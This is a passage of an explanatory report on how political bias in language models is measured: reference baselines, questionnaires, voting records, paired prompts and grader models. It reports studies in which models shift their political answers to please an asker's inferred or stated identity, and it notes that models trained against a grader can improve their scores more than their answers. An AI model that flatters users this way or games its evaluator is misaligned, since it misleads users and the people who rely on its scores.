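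The results by topic do not fit Hagendorff's explanation well. If learning scientific facts had pushed the models left, the left lean should be among the strongest on climate change. For the models trained on truth, adding each topic's own term to the main term gives about −0.23 on labour unions, −0.07 on climate change, +0.03 on taxation and +0.15 on the death penalty, where negative values indicate a left lean. The lean was strongest on unions, a topic general science barely covers, and it reversed on taxation and the death penalty.

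Fulay and colleagues looked for other causes. Before training, they removed the political content they found, which made up about 2% of the misconceptions data and less than 1% of the rest. They also tested whether true statements and left-wing statements merely share a style, using a simple model that learns from runs of up to three words. This model showed a similar lean only for the facts written by language models, so similar short phrases do not explain most of the result.

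Subtler differences in tone could still matter. In one pair, the left-leaning statement says that clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one says that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. A reward model might score the first higher because it sounds more hopeful. The models may also have linked left-wing opinions with reliable sources during pretraining, before the researchers trained them on truthfulness. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. They also did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so it is unknown whether such a small preference would be noticeable in its answers.

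### One question answered four ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the United States should raise its tariffs on imported steel.

The chatbot could refuse to answer both protectionists and free traders. This would treat them equally and express no opinion, but the effects would not be neutral, because silence favours whichever policy is already in force. OpenAI's definition of bias also includes refusing without a valid reason.

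A balanced survey of the arguments about a tariff meets the standard of equal treatment by giving equal space to steelworkers' jobs and national defence on one side, and to higher prices and foreign retaliation on the other. Stray and colleagues found that approval of such answers was, on average, less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took the reader's side. The survey would stop being objective if it also gave equal space to the claim that foreign producers pay the whole tariff.

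The chatbot could instead report the expert consensus, which is that tariffs usually cost a country more than they bring in. The aim is neutral if the developer applies the same rule when the evidence is awkward for the left, as it is on rent control, which most economists think reduces the supply of housing. The effects are not neutral, since the answer will move some users towards free trade. The answer also goes beyond the evidence if it ends with a flat "no", because economists can estimate the cost of each job saved but have no special authority on whether preserving a steel town is worth that cost.

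Finally, the chatbot could match its answer to the user, giving protectionists the case for the tariff and free traders the case against. Fisher and colleagues call this reflective neutrality. It serves both sides equally, but it violates uniform neutrality because the answer depends on who is asking. It also violates objectivity if the facts change along with the argument.

A developer can combine these methods by having the chatbot give everyone the same evidence on prices and jobs, explain the disagreement over values, and argue for either side on request. That would be accurate and treat both sides equally. But the developer would still have to decide that the evidence on prices is settled and that the value of a domestic steel industry in wartime is not, and a protectionist could object to that decision.

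## Measuring bias without an unbiased baseline

Tests of political bias measure how far a model's answers are from a reference point. In the simplest form:

score = model's position − reference position

A tester can estimate a model's political position by asking it questions. Measuring bias also requires a reference position to compare it with, and there is no model, person or text that all sides accept as unbiased. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combines four methods because critics can argue that any single method has its own calibration bias.

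Suppose a scale runs from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), and Model A scores 40 and Model B scores 46.

| Reference point (invented) | Its position | Model A's score | Model B's score | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 50 | −10 | −4 | 6 |
| A European electorate | 40 | 0 | +6 | 6 |
| A panel of experts | 30 | +10 | +16 | 6 |

Model A is left of the US public, level with the European electorate and right of the experts. Model B is 6 points to the right of Model A whichever group is the baseline, because changing the baseline shifts both models' scores by the same amount. A tester can therefore show that one model is to the left of another without choosing a baseline, provided both answer the same questions. Deciding which model is less biased does require a baseline, because Model B is closer to the US public and Model A is closer to the other two groups.

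Researchers have tried at least six substitutes for an agreed neutral point: survey averages, party positions, equal treatment of opposed requests, the judgement of users from both parties, written reference answers, and comparisons among models, languages or versions.

### Survey averages

Opinion surveys record what a carefully sampled public thinks. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tests nine models on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, it compares the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of Americans who chose that answer.

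The comparison has to take account of the order of the answers. Suppose everyone surveyed chose "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always chose the second option would be much closer to the public than one that always chose the last, but a measure that ignored order would count both as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other when moving a share by one step costs the size of that share. They divide it by its largest possible value, *N* − 1 for *N* answers, so that it runs from 0 to 1. If *P*(*k*) and *Q*(*k*) are the shares of each group on the first *k* answers, then:

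distance = ( |*P*(1) − *Q*(1)| + … + |*P*(*N*−1) − *Q*(*N*−1)| ) ÷ (*N* − 1)

If a model's probabilities on a four-point scale are (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), its running totals over the first three answers are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A group that answers (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) has running totals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. Only the third total differs, by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1 ÷ 3 = 0.033. A group that answers (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has totals of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and sum to 1, so the distance is 1 ÷ 3 = 0.333. Subtracting the distance from 1 and averaging over all questions gives an alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses the same score with Asian public opinion as the reference.

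This distance does not show which way a model leans. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) determines the direction by measuring the model's distance from Democrats and from Republicans separately and recording which is smaller.

A large distance can also occur without any slant. If half the public chose the first answer and half the last, while a model split its probability evenly between the two middle answers, the distance would again be 0.333. But the public and the model would have the same average, halfway along the scale. The model's answers would understate how divided the public is without favouring either side.

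Using a survey average as the point of zero bias assumes that the public's view is the right standard. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and warn against optimising for it, since exactly matching American opinion may be undesirable. A model that repeated a prejudice or factual error common among the public would score well. Survey answers also become outdated. Törnberg and Schimmel tested models in April 2026 against answers that Pew had collected between 2017 and 2021, so a model that reflected a more recent change in opinion could appear slanted.

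### Party positions and voting records

Parties take positions on far more questions than surveys cover. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) asked older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, to vote for or against thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The study removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the proposed actions.

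To turn votes into political positions, Chen and colleagues used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place European parties on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale is economic, from left to right, and the other is social, from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each party's expert scores from its votes, then applied it to the language models' votes.

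The models' positions differed by country. On the Dutch economic scale they scored about 4 to 6, level with progressive and centre-left parties. On the Dutch social scale they scored about 5 to 6, near the Christian Democrats and far from the progressive parties, which scored 1 to 2. In Norway the models were much closer to the main progressive parties, and in Spain they were further right on economics. The motions, languages and parties all differed, so a result from one parliament doesn't show where a model would stand in another.

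Voting records locate a model among the parties but do not show which position is neutral. Chen and colleagues call the area around 5, the middle of the experts' economic scale, centre-left on the Dutch map because of the parties in it. Using parties as the reference also assumes that they cover the range of reasonable opinion. A tester would miss a bias that every party in parliament shared, such as neglect of people who cannot vote.

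A model's tendency to agree can also look like ideology. A model that voted for almost every motion would resemble whichever parties support the most motions. Törnberg and Schimmel found a similar problem in the Political Compass, an online quiz that many researchers give to language models. Of its 62 statements, agreement counts as right-wing on 36 and left-wing on 20. On a scale from −2 to +2, a model that mildly agreed with every statement would score (36 − 20) ÷ 62, or 0.26 to the right.

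One of Rozado's four methods compares models' writing with two-word phrases that Democrats or Republicans in the US Congress use much more than their opponents do. This implies that a text is neutral if it resembles both parties' language equally. But Rozado notes that Democratic phrases such as "gun violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". If so, a model that wrote ordinary English would appear to lean towards the Democrats. The method has some outside support, since its results for 48 news outlets correlated at 0.80 with ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies news media by political bias.

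### Equal treatment of opposed requests

Paired prompts seem to need no outside reference, because a score of zero means the model helped both sides equally. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics, to compare models without having to decide where the political centre is.

Testing a model with pairs of opposing requests still assumes a neutral baseline, because the tester defines balance by choosing which requests count as opposites. Suppose a model is wary of drastic proposals on either side. One tester asks it to argue for a modest rise in the minimum wage and then for abolishing the minimum wage. The model helps more with the first request and appears to lean left. Another tester asks it to argue for tripling the minimum wage and then for leaving it unchanged. The same model helps more with the second request and appears to lean right.

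Testers also choose which topics to include and how much each one counts. Anthropic focused on current American politics and gave every pair equal weight, although it suggests an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. With equal weights, fair treatment of many minor issues can outweigh unfair treatment of abortion.

Sometimes the two sides of a pair do not correspond to left and right. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to argue for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. A grader model judged the "for" side to have received more help 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. But the "for" side supports "environmental policies" on one topic and "defense operations" on another, so the overall figure does not measure a lean to the left. Answers judged unequal were most common on gender, immigration and climate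 change.

Testers must also decide what counts as equal help. Anthropic warns that the more features a test compares, the fewer models will pass. Almost every model would fail if both answers had to contain "although" within the first ten words. But a test that compared only length would miss cases where one answer used more persuasive language than the other. Grader models can also apply the same standard differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes passed a pair of answers when one seemed helpful and neutral but did not carry out the request.

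Testing for symmetry makes sense only if both requests deserve equal help. A model that wrote equally confident essays for and against the safety of vaccines would pass. Testers would also miss faults that both answers share, and they couldn't use the method to detect slant in replies to open questions with no natural opposite, such as "What should I know about the minimum wage?"

### Readers' judgements and written standards

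Some researchers ask users from both parties to rate answers, and treat an answer as neutral if neither group thinks it favours the other side. This assumes that readers can recognise slant and that both groups judge by similar standards. Readers may not notice when an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard, or relies on an assumption that both parties share.

Another option is to write down what a neutral answer should look like. OpenAI wrote reference answers to its test questions to illustrate its standard of objectivity, though even these do not score zero for bias on its test. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* uses a written definition based on Wikipedia's neutrality policy and asks several language models to rate articles from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". The models were chosen partly for their different political leanings, to make a shared slant less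 likely.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives its grader model two example texts, one left-wing and one right-wing. The grader places an answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means balanced. What counts as balanced therefore depends on the examples. If the left-wing text were mild and the right-wing text extreme, an answer halfway between them would lean right.

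A written standard lets others inspect the tester's idea of neutrality. But using one still means assuming that the people who wrote it, and the people or models that apply it, have no slant of their own. If they share the tested model's slant, the test will probably not reveal it.

### Comparing models, versions and languages

Without an unbiased baseline, a tester can still measure differences between models. Rozado converts the results of all four methods to a common scale, averages them and ranks 20 chatbots. The ranking shows which models lean further left than others by these measures, but a different mix of methods might change the order. The ranking also cannot reveal a bias that all the models have to the same degree. Comparing successive versions of a model has the same limit. A developer can show that a new version scores better than the last one, but both may share a fault that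 the test does not measure.

Amayuelas and colleagues use each model as its own reference. For every combination of model, language and topic, they had the model write ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten in response to neutral requests. They converted the passages into lists of numbers that represent their content and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the arguments for the position from those against it. The classifier then scored the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (similar to the model's arguments against) to +1 (similar to its arguments for).

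This makes it possible to test whether a model's version of neutral writing shifts when the user changes language. It did, and the shift was similar in all 11 models. After Amayuelas and colleagues excluded variation among prompts on the same topic in the same language, language accounted for 62% of the remaining differences and the choice of model for 12%. Most of the language effect depended on the topic, so no language was consistently further towards one side. The researchers used only one set of translations, so some of the effect may come from its wording.

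The method assumes that the midpoint between a model's own arguments for and against a position is neutral. If a model argues strongly for immigration and weakly against it, a passage halfway between the two may still favour immigration. Amayuelas and colleagues can show that a model's neutral point differs between Thai and English, but not which language's point is closer to neutral.

### Reliability and validity

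A test of political bias should be both reliable and valid, whatever its reference point. It is reliable if its score stays the same when someone runs it again or changes an unimportant detail. It is valid if it measures the slant that users encounter in practice. A test can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high.

Averaging many answers makes a score more reliable. Amayuelas and colleagues split the passages for each combination in half and checked how well the two sets of scores agreed. The correlation was 0.93 for averages across models, but only 0.40 for a single model in one language on one topic. Supporting a claim such as "this model is biased about immigration in Greek" would therefore take many more than ten passages.

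Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found much steadier results on three political questionnaires. They tested seven models with ten wordings of the instructions, and the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores on each scale they reported. Amayuelas and colleagues, by contrast, found that 88% of all variation came from differences among prompts on the same topic in the same language. The two findings are compatible because Sakhawat and colleagues kept the questions fixed and combined dozens of answers into each score, while Amayuelas and colleagues varied the requests and scored individual passages.

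Steady scores can still be misleading. The Political Compass's social scale is meant to run from libertarian to authoritarian, but Sakhawat and colleagues found that models' scores on it had almost no correlation (0.03) with their scores on another questionnaire's authority scale, and a strong correlation (0.72) with their scores on a scale of cultural progressivism. The models' questionnaire scores also did not predict their mistakes when they labelled the political bias of 1,063 news articles. A questionnaire score may therefore reveal little about how a model will handle a different political task.

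A model too weak to answer the questions coherently can also score near zero, since random answers tend to cancel out. Models with only pretraining scored close to the centre on Rozado's questionnaires but leaned slightly left on the other three methods. Rozado suggests that their often incoherent answers may explain the difference. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) similarly predicts that central scores from very small models often reflect a weak signal rather than moderate politics.

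Agreement between graders is evidence of reliability, but it does not establish validity. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Two language models may agree because they have learned the same blind spots. Comparing a score with human judgement is a better check, though the match can be weak. The classifier that Amayuelas and colleagues used correlated with human raters at only 0.31 to 0.37 on individual passages, while the humans correlated with each other at 0.64. The classifier's correlation with human raters was higher for topic averages, at 0.51 to 0.77.

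The test can change how a model answers. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models which answer a person asking a survey question wanted to hear. Given no information about that person, the models named the answer Democrats favour 75% of the time. Most described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a neutral prompt is hard to define, because any wording may suggest something about who is asking. The model's position, which seemed the easy part of the formula to observe, therefore also depends on the tester's choices.

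Realistic conditions matter for the same reason. According to Stanford GSB, one large study of user ratings was designed to obtain answers like those typical users would see, and it included questions that the participants themselves wanted to ask. A test by The Washington Post shows how much artificial conditions can affect a result. The newspaper limited GPT-5.5's answers to political questions to 30 words and reported that 80% of them gave only left-leaning arguments. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a rerun in which the share fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the newspaper's standing instructions. The share that ChatGPT's users see may still differ from 34%, because the product has standing instructions of its own.

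## Questionnaires and forced-choice tests

Many published findings that language models lean left come from questionnaires written for people. The best known is the Political Compass, which includes statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into scores from −10 to +10 on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

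Researchers usually give a model the quiz one statement at a time. Sakhawat and colleagues presented the quiz to models as a "standardized political attitude survey for academic research", listed a short code for each permitted answer and told the models not to explain their choices. A program collected the codes and submitted them to the quiz's website for scoring. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers ran every quiz ten times per model, clearing the conversation between runs.

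The website keeps its scoring formula private. *Navigating the digital spectrum* recovered it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and calculating the weights that would produce the returned scores. The paper found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points per statement, and the social score by 0.47. A model that reversed five strong economic answers would therefore move by more than a quarter of the economic scale.

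### What the questionnaires found

Törnberg and Schimmel trace the finding that language models lean left to 2023. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte gave ChatGPT the Political Compass test that year and placed it on the libertarian left. Santurkar and colleagues found that leading models' survey answers were closer to those of educated, liberal Americans than to those of the general public. In 2024, Rozado reported that models also leaned left on a range of questionnaires. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites that consistency to justify using the Compass alone, but acknowledges that fixed answers miss much of what a model might write.

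Newer models gave similar results. Sakhawat and colleagues tested 26 models available in late 2025 on the Compass and two other online quizzes, SapplyValues and 8Values. On the Compass, 25 of the 26 scored in the libertarian-left quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was economically left and slightly authoritarian. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest from the centre, at −6.5 on the economic scale and −7.8 on the social one. xAI's Grok 4 was close to the centre on economics (−0.4) but clearly libertarian (−5.8). Grok 4.1 Fast, which the researchers added for a separate test of wording, was right of centre on economics (+3.0).

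Parliamentary votes are a forced-choice test with more realistic content. Chen and colleagues used 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, and let models abstain only on the Spanish ones. In all three countries, the models agreed most often with left-wing parties and least often with right-wing ones, such as the Party for Freedom in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain. But on the experts' social scale, the same Dutch votes placed the models near the Christian Democrats, so two reasonable ways of summarising the votes gave different answers about which parties the models were closest to.

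Chen and colleagues then attributed each motion to every party without changing its text. If a model supported 60% of motions with no party named and 50% of the same motions under one party's name, its score for that party would be −10. Right-wing parties' names reduced support most consistently, and GPT-4o mini showed this pattern in all three countries. Some smaller models behaved differently. Llama 2 7B supported more motions whichever Spanish party was named, while DeepSeek 7B supported fewer under almost every Spanish party's name.

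These results show that a party's name can change a model's vote, but they don't explain why. The motions were presented without their preambles, so the name may have been a clue to what a brief proposal would mean in practice. Someone might reasonably interpret "review the asylum procedure" differently depending on who proposed it.

In a related test, models predict votes instead of casting them. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models predicted the votes of members of the European Parliament more accurately for left-leaning and centrist groups, but predicted the far right better than the far left. This accuracy measures a model's knowledge of each group, not its agreement with that group.

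### Removing the forced choice

A forced-choice test records which side a model picks when it has to pick one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined what happens when a model doesn't have to choose. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass test, ten of which pressed the model to choose one of the four answers.

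Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the statements and the four options without that pressure. Three of the four GPT versions never chose an option, and the fourth did so once. Even the model that chose most often, from the French company Mistral, did so for only 75.8% of the statements. The researchers then read 100 replies that did not count as valid answers. In 95 of them, the model said it could not hold an opinion. It argued both sides in 63, argued one side in 22 and refused to answer in 6. The quiz therefore cannot score the two-sided answers that a developer aiming for neutrality would want.

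The researchers also tried four ways of forcing a choice. The most extreme warned that otherwise the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. GPT-4 still almost never chose an answer. Meta's Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt included the threats. A published score may therefore depend on the wording of the instruction to choose, which many of the earlier studies did not print.

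Small changes in wording also changed the scores. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceived" the statements, it scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. This shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass website's own chart for the 2020 election. But the model stayed on the libertarian left in all ten wordings, as did the Mistral model they tested the same way.

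In a more realistic test, Röttger and colleagues asked these two models to write something, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and the Mistral model did so on 23. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements moved the models to the right. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement, so some of the original lean may have come from a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

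Sakhawat and colleagues tested seven newer models with the same ten wordings and got much steadier scores. The wording explained at most 2% of the variation among them. The models ranged from −6.3 to +3.0 on economics, and a spread that wide makes any other influence look small, but the scores also moved little in absolute terms, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points on the Compass scales. Newer models may be steadier. The researchers also kept the rest of the prompt fixed, including its announcement of an academic survey, so they varied only a small part of what the models read.

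### Which test choices move the score

*Navigating the digital spectrum*, from September 2026, varied far more of the test. It gave the Compass to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, and varied the introduction, the wording and position of the instructions, and the order of the answers and their labels (letters or numbers). Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sampled 300, spread evenly over the possibilities. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each of the four answers, which avoids the randomness of a single reply.

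Language was among the strongest influences, often changing a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Scores in Slovenian or Persian changed about as much as scores in French or German, and the researchers attribute the differences more to translation and word choice than to a separate political outlook in each language. The wording of the instructions and the format of the answers also had considerable effects, while storing the model's numbers at lower precision, a common way to make it cheaper to run, had the least effect. The larger models' average scores were still on the libertarian left.

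The order of the answers matters because models sometimes favour an option for its position. With the answers in their standard order, a model that always picked the first would score more than four points from the centre of the social scale, regardless of the statements' content. The researchers cancelled this out by reversing the order and the labels in some configurations. Few earlier studies had checked for such effects.

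An introduction with a sentence telling the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had an even larger effect on some models. In English-language tests where models wrote an answer before choosing an option, it moved social scores in the authoritarian direction for all 12 model versions, by between 0.6 and 3.1 points. Agreement with a statement about the superiority of "our race" rose by 1.3 steps on the four-step answer scale. But agreement that astrology "accurately explains many things", which has no political side, rose by almost as much, 1.2 steps. The sentence seems to have made the models more willing to agree with anything, which the Compass scored as a political shift.

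The researchers also asked the models to answer as a centrist. The largest Gemma model then answered "strongly" on 21% of economic statements, down from 61%, but its share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. Its leanings were much the same, but milder. The second-largest Gemma model scored −2.7 on economics by default, +6.9 when asked to play a free-market advocate, and −7.4 when asked to play a Marxist. An explicit role can therefore outweigh a model's default lean.

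### How answers change with the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel varied only what the questioner disclosed about their own politics, without asking the models to play a role. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 on the Compass, on 25 questions from Pew's quiz for sorting Americans into political types, and on 1,540 Pew survey questions. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

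When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three tests. The lean was modest on the full set of survey questions, where the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of questions, and stronger on the questions that divide the parties most. The researchers asked the 500 most divisive questions again with a short opening sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." For the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

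| What the asker disclosed | Questions on which the model's answer was closer to Democrats' (range across six models) | Replies naming the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative sentence cut the share of questions on which models sided with Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Compass, five crossed from left to right and GPT-4o stayed on the left. Repeated runs gave nearly the same results, so random variation does not explain the shifts.

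The progressive sentence had a much smaller effect. The shift towards the conservative asker was eight times as large as that towards the progressive one when measured by the average distance between the models' answers and each party's, and roughly three times as large when measured by the share of questions.

A ceiling effect may explain much of this difference. The models already sided with Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions, so a progressive asker could move them left on only the remaining quarter. Törnberg and Schimmel weigh this explanation against another, that training has made models resist conservative cues. They found that the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for a conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and least far left for a progressive one (−0.79). They argue that a ceiling would produce this pattern, whereas models with firm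 left-wing commitments should have moved less for a conservative.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlation is also partly a result of arithmetic, because if all the models end up in a similar place for a conservative asker, those that started furthest left must have moved the most. The ceiling explanation is still plausible, but if it is right, the weak effect of the progressive sentence is not evidence that the models were already treating the asker as a progressive.

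The better evidence for that idea is that models usually predicted that an unidentified asker would want the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models treat the asker as an academic and adapt to the politics they associate with academics. Telling the models that an academic was testing them barely changed their answers, as one would expect if they were already treating the asker as one.

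Other results from the same experiment suggest otherwise. When asked to rate the likely asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models gave an average of 3.9, almost exactly the midpoint. In other versions, the asker claimed to be an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing homework. If the left lean were mostly an attempt to please an academic, the retiree should have removed much of it. The retiree and the ordinary American moved answers away from Democrats', but less than a tenth as much as the conservative did, and the student made almost no difference. A model might also name the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants only because it was about to give that answer itself.

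Another objection is that a model might read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift. But they found the same pattern, though smaller, when the asker said only that they worked for a progressive or a conservative think tank, which is harder to mistake for an instruction.

Törnberg and Schimmel call the left lean real under the usual test conditions and say they have not shown that it would disappear under a neutral prompt, if one could be written. They also caution that a model's account of what an asker wants may not describe how the model produced its answer. Their result covers only six models and American politics, but it shows that a score from a single prompt is a poor guide to how a model will answer when it has information about the user's politics.

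### Separating who the user is from what the user thinks

The conservative asker in that experiment disclosed an identity but no opinions. Fu and colleagues measured the effects of identity and opinions separately in August 2026, without a questionnaire. Thirteen models each wrote short commentaries on 450 invented news items that contained evidence for both sides of a policy dispute. Some prompts added a description of the user's political group, some added a first-person opinion, and some added both. Three grader models scored each commentary from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

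All 13 models moved towards the politics of the user's group even when the user had expressed no opinion. Models therefore accommodate the asker outside multiple-choice questions too. However, the prompts asked for an opinion and described the group in some detail, which is a stronger hint than a passing remark in an ordinary conversation.

The models that responded most to users' identities tended to respond least to their opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the largest gap in the study between its commentaries for right-wing and left-wing identities, at 15.8 points. When users stated an opinion without an identity, it moved slightly against them. Llama 3.3 70B showed the reverse pattern, with a gap of 4.6 points for identities and 10.3 for opinions. Kimi K2.5 would have ranked among the most independent models in a sycophancy test that used only stated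 opinions.

When a user supplied both an identity and an opinion, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts and usually close to the larger one. If identity and opinion conflicted, some models followed the identity. When a user from a group that Pew calls "Committed Conservatives" argued for a left-wing position, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both moved almost seven points to the right. Their answers suited a typical member of the group, even though the user had just disagreed with it. The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain, because the graders agreed less often on these prompts and their scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63).

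Readers may also find slant harder to notice when it comes from the user's identity than when it comes from a stated opinion, because many of the answers that moved towards the user's group still looked balanced. The graders found that 9% of commentaries left out one side's facts when the model knew nothing about the user, compared with 28% when the user stated an opinion and 20% when the user disclosed an identity. The share that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38% with an opinion and to 30% with an identity.

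### What a questionnaire score supports

Questionnaires are most useful for comparing models that have taken the same test under the same conditions, particularly on economics. In Sakhawat and colleagues' audit, models' economic scores on the Compass correlated at 0.92 with those on 8Values and at 0.91 with those on SapplyValues. The wording of one prompt is very unlikely to produce a gap as large as the nine points between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast on the Compass.

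Small gaps deserve much less confidence, and so does a moderate model's placement to the left or right of centre. Grok 4 was slightly left of centre on the Compass's economic scale but slightly right of centre on the other two quizzes' economic scales, so a headline could have called it left-wing or right-wing depending on the quiz.

The finding that models lean left is better supported than any single score because it recurs across questionnaires, parliaments, languages and most developers' models. It describes how models answer when given a political statement, a short list of answers and no information about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that testers vary the asker's identity and report both the default answers and how much they change. A model that scores −1 for everyone and a model that scores −1 by default but +1 for conservatives would get the same score on an ordinary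 audit, even though conservatives would get very different answers from the two.

Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to the setting they tested. For example, survey evidence can support the claim that GPT-5's answers to these questions were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' when the asker disclosed nothing, but "GPT-5 is left-wing" is too broad. They recommend directly testing the essays and explanations that people request before making claims about them.

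## Tests of free-form answers, including the developers' own

People usually ask a chatbot to do things like explain a policy, draft a letter to an editor or improve an essay, and rarely ask it to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". Questionnaires also cannot score the two-sided answers that models often give when they don't have to pick an option. OpenAI says that multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of everyday use and miss slant in framing or emphasis.

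Free-form answers are more realistic but harder to score. Someone has to read and judge each answer, and a large test can produce more than 100,000 of them. Most testers therefore use a grader model, so their results depend on the grader as well as on the model under test.

### OpenAI's questions with five slants

In October 2025 OpenAI published results from about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On border policy, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

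GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, graded the replies. It checked each reply for the five faults that OpenAI counts as political bias, such as amplifying the user's stance or covering one side selectively, and gave it a score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI used its reference answers to check the grader. Even these answers do not score zero, so a small positive score is not necessarily a fault that a better model could avoid.

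Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All four models most often went wrong by stating opinions as their own, covering one side more fully or amplifying the user's language. They seldom refused a political question or dismissed the user's view.

Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount. The average score therefore depends on the mix of questions. If a model scores 0 on three neutral or mildly slanted versions of a question and 0.25 on two charged versions, its average is 0.10. A tester who dropped the charged versions would report 0, or no bias.

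In OpenAI's test, charged liberal questions pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel seem to have found the opposite, since a conservative asker moved models' questionnaire answers much more than a progressive one did. Both results could be correct, because Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far answers moved from the model's default, while OpenAI measured how far they were from its standard of objectivity. If a model's default is slightly left of that standard, a liberal question moves its answer further from the standard, while a conservative question first moves it closer. OpenAI's scores don't record whether an answer leans left or right, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

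The company also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. Those responses include recipes, computer code and homework, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political responses were biased. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how seldom people ask politically slanted questions.

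The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the improvement rests on OpenAI's own evaluation and definitions. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that the company never defines bias and instead tests for certain conversational behaviours. The five faults amount to a working definition, but Edwards is right that most of them concern how the model expresses itself. A calm, two-sided answer containing a false statistic that helped one party might have none of these faults.

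OpenAI built the test both to evaluate its models and to train them. When a model learns to satisfy a particular grader, its score can improve more than its answers do, and OpenAI used one of the tested models as the grader.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

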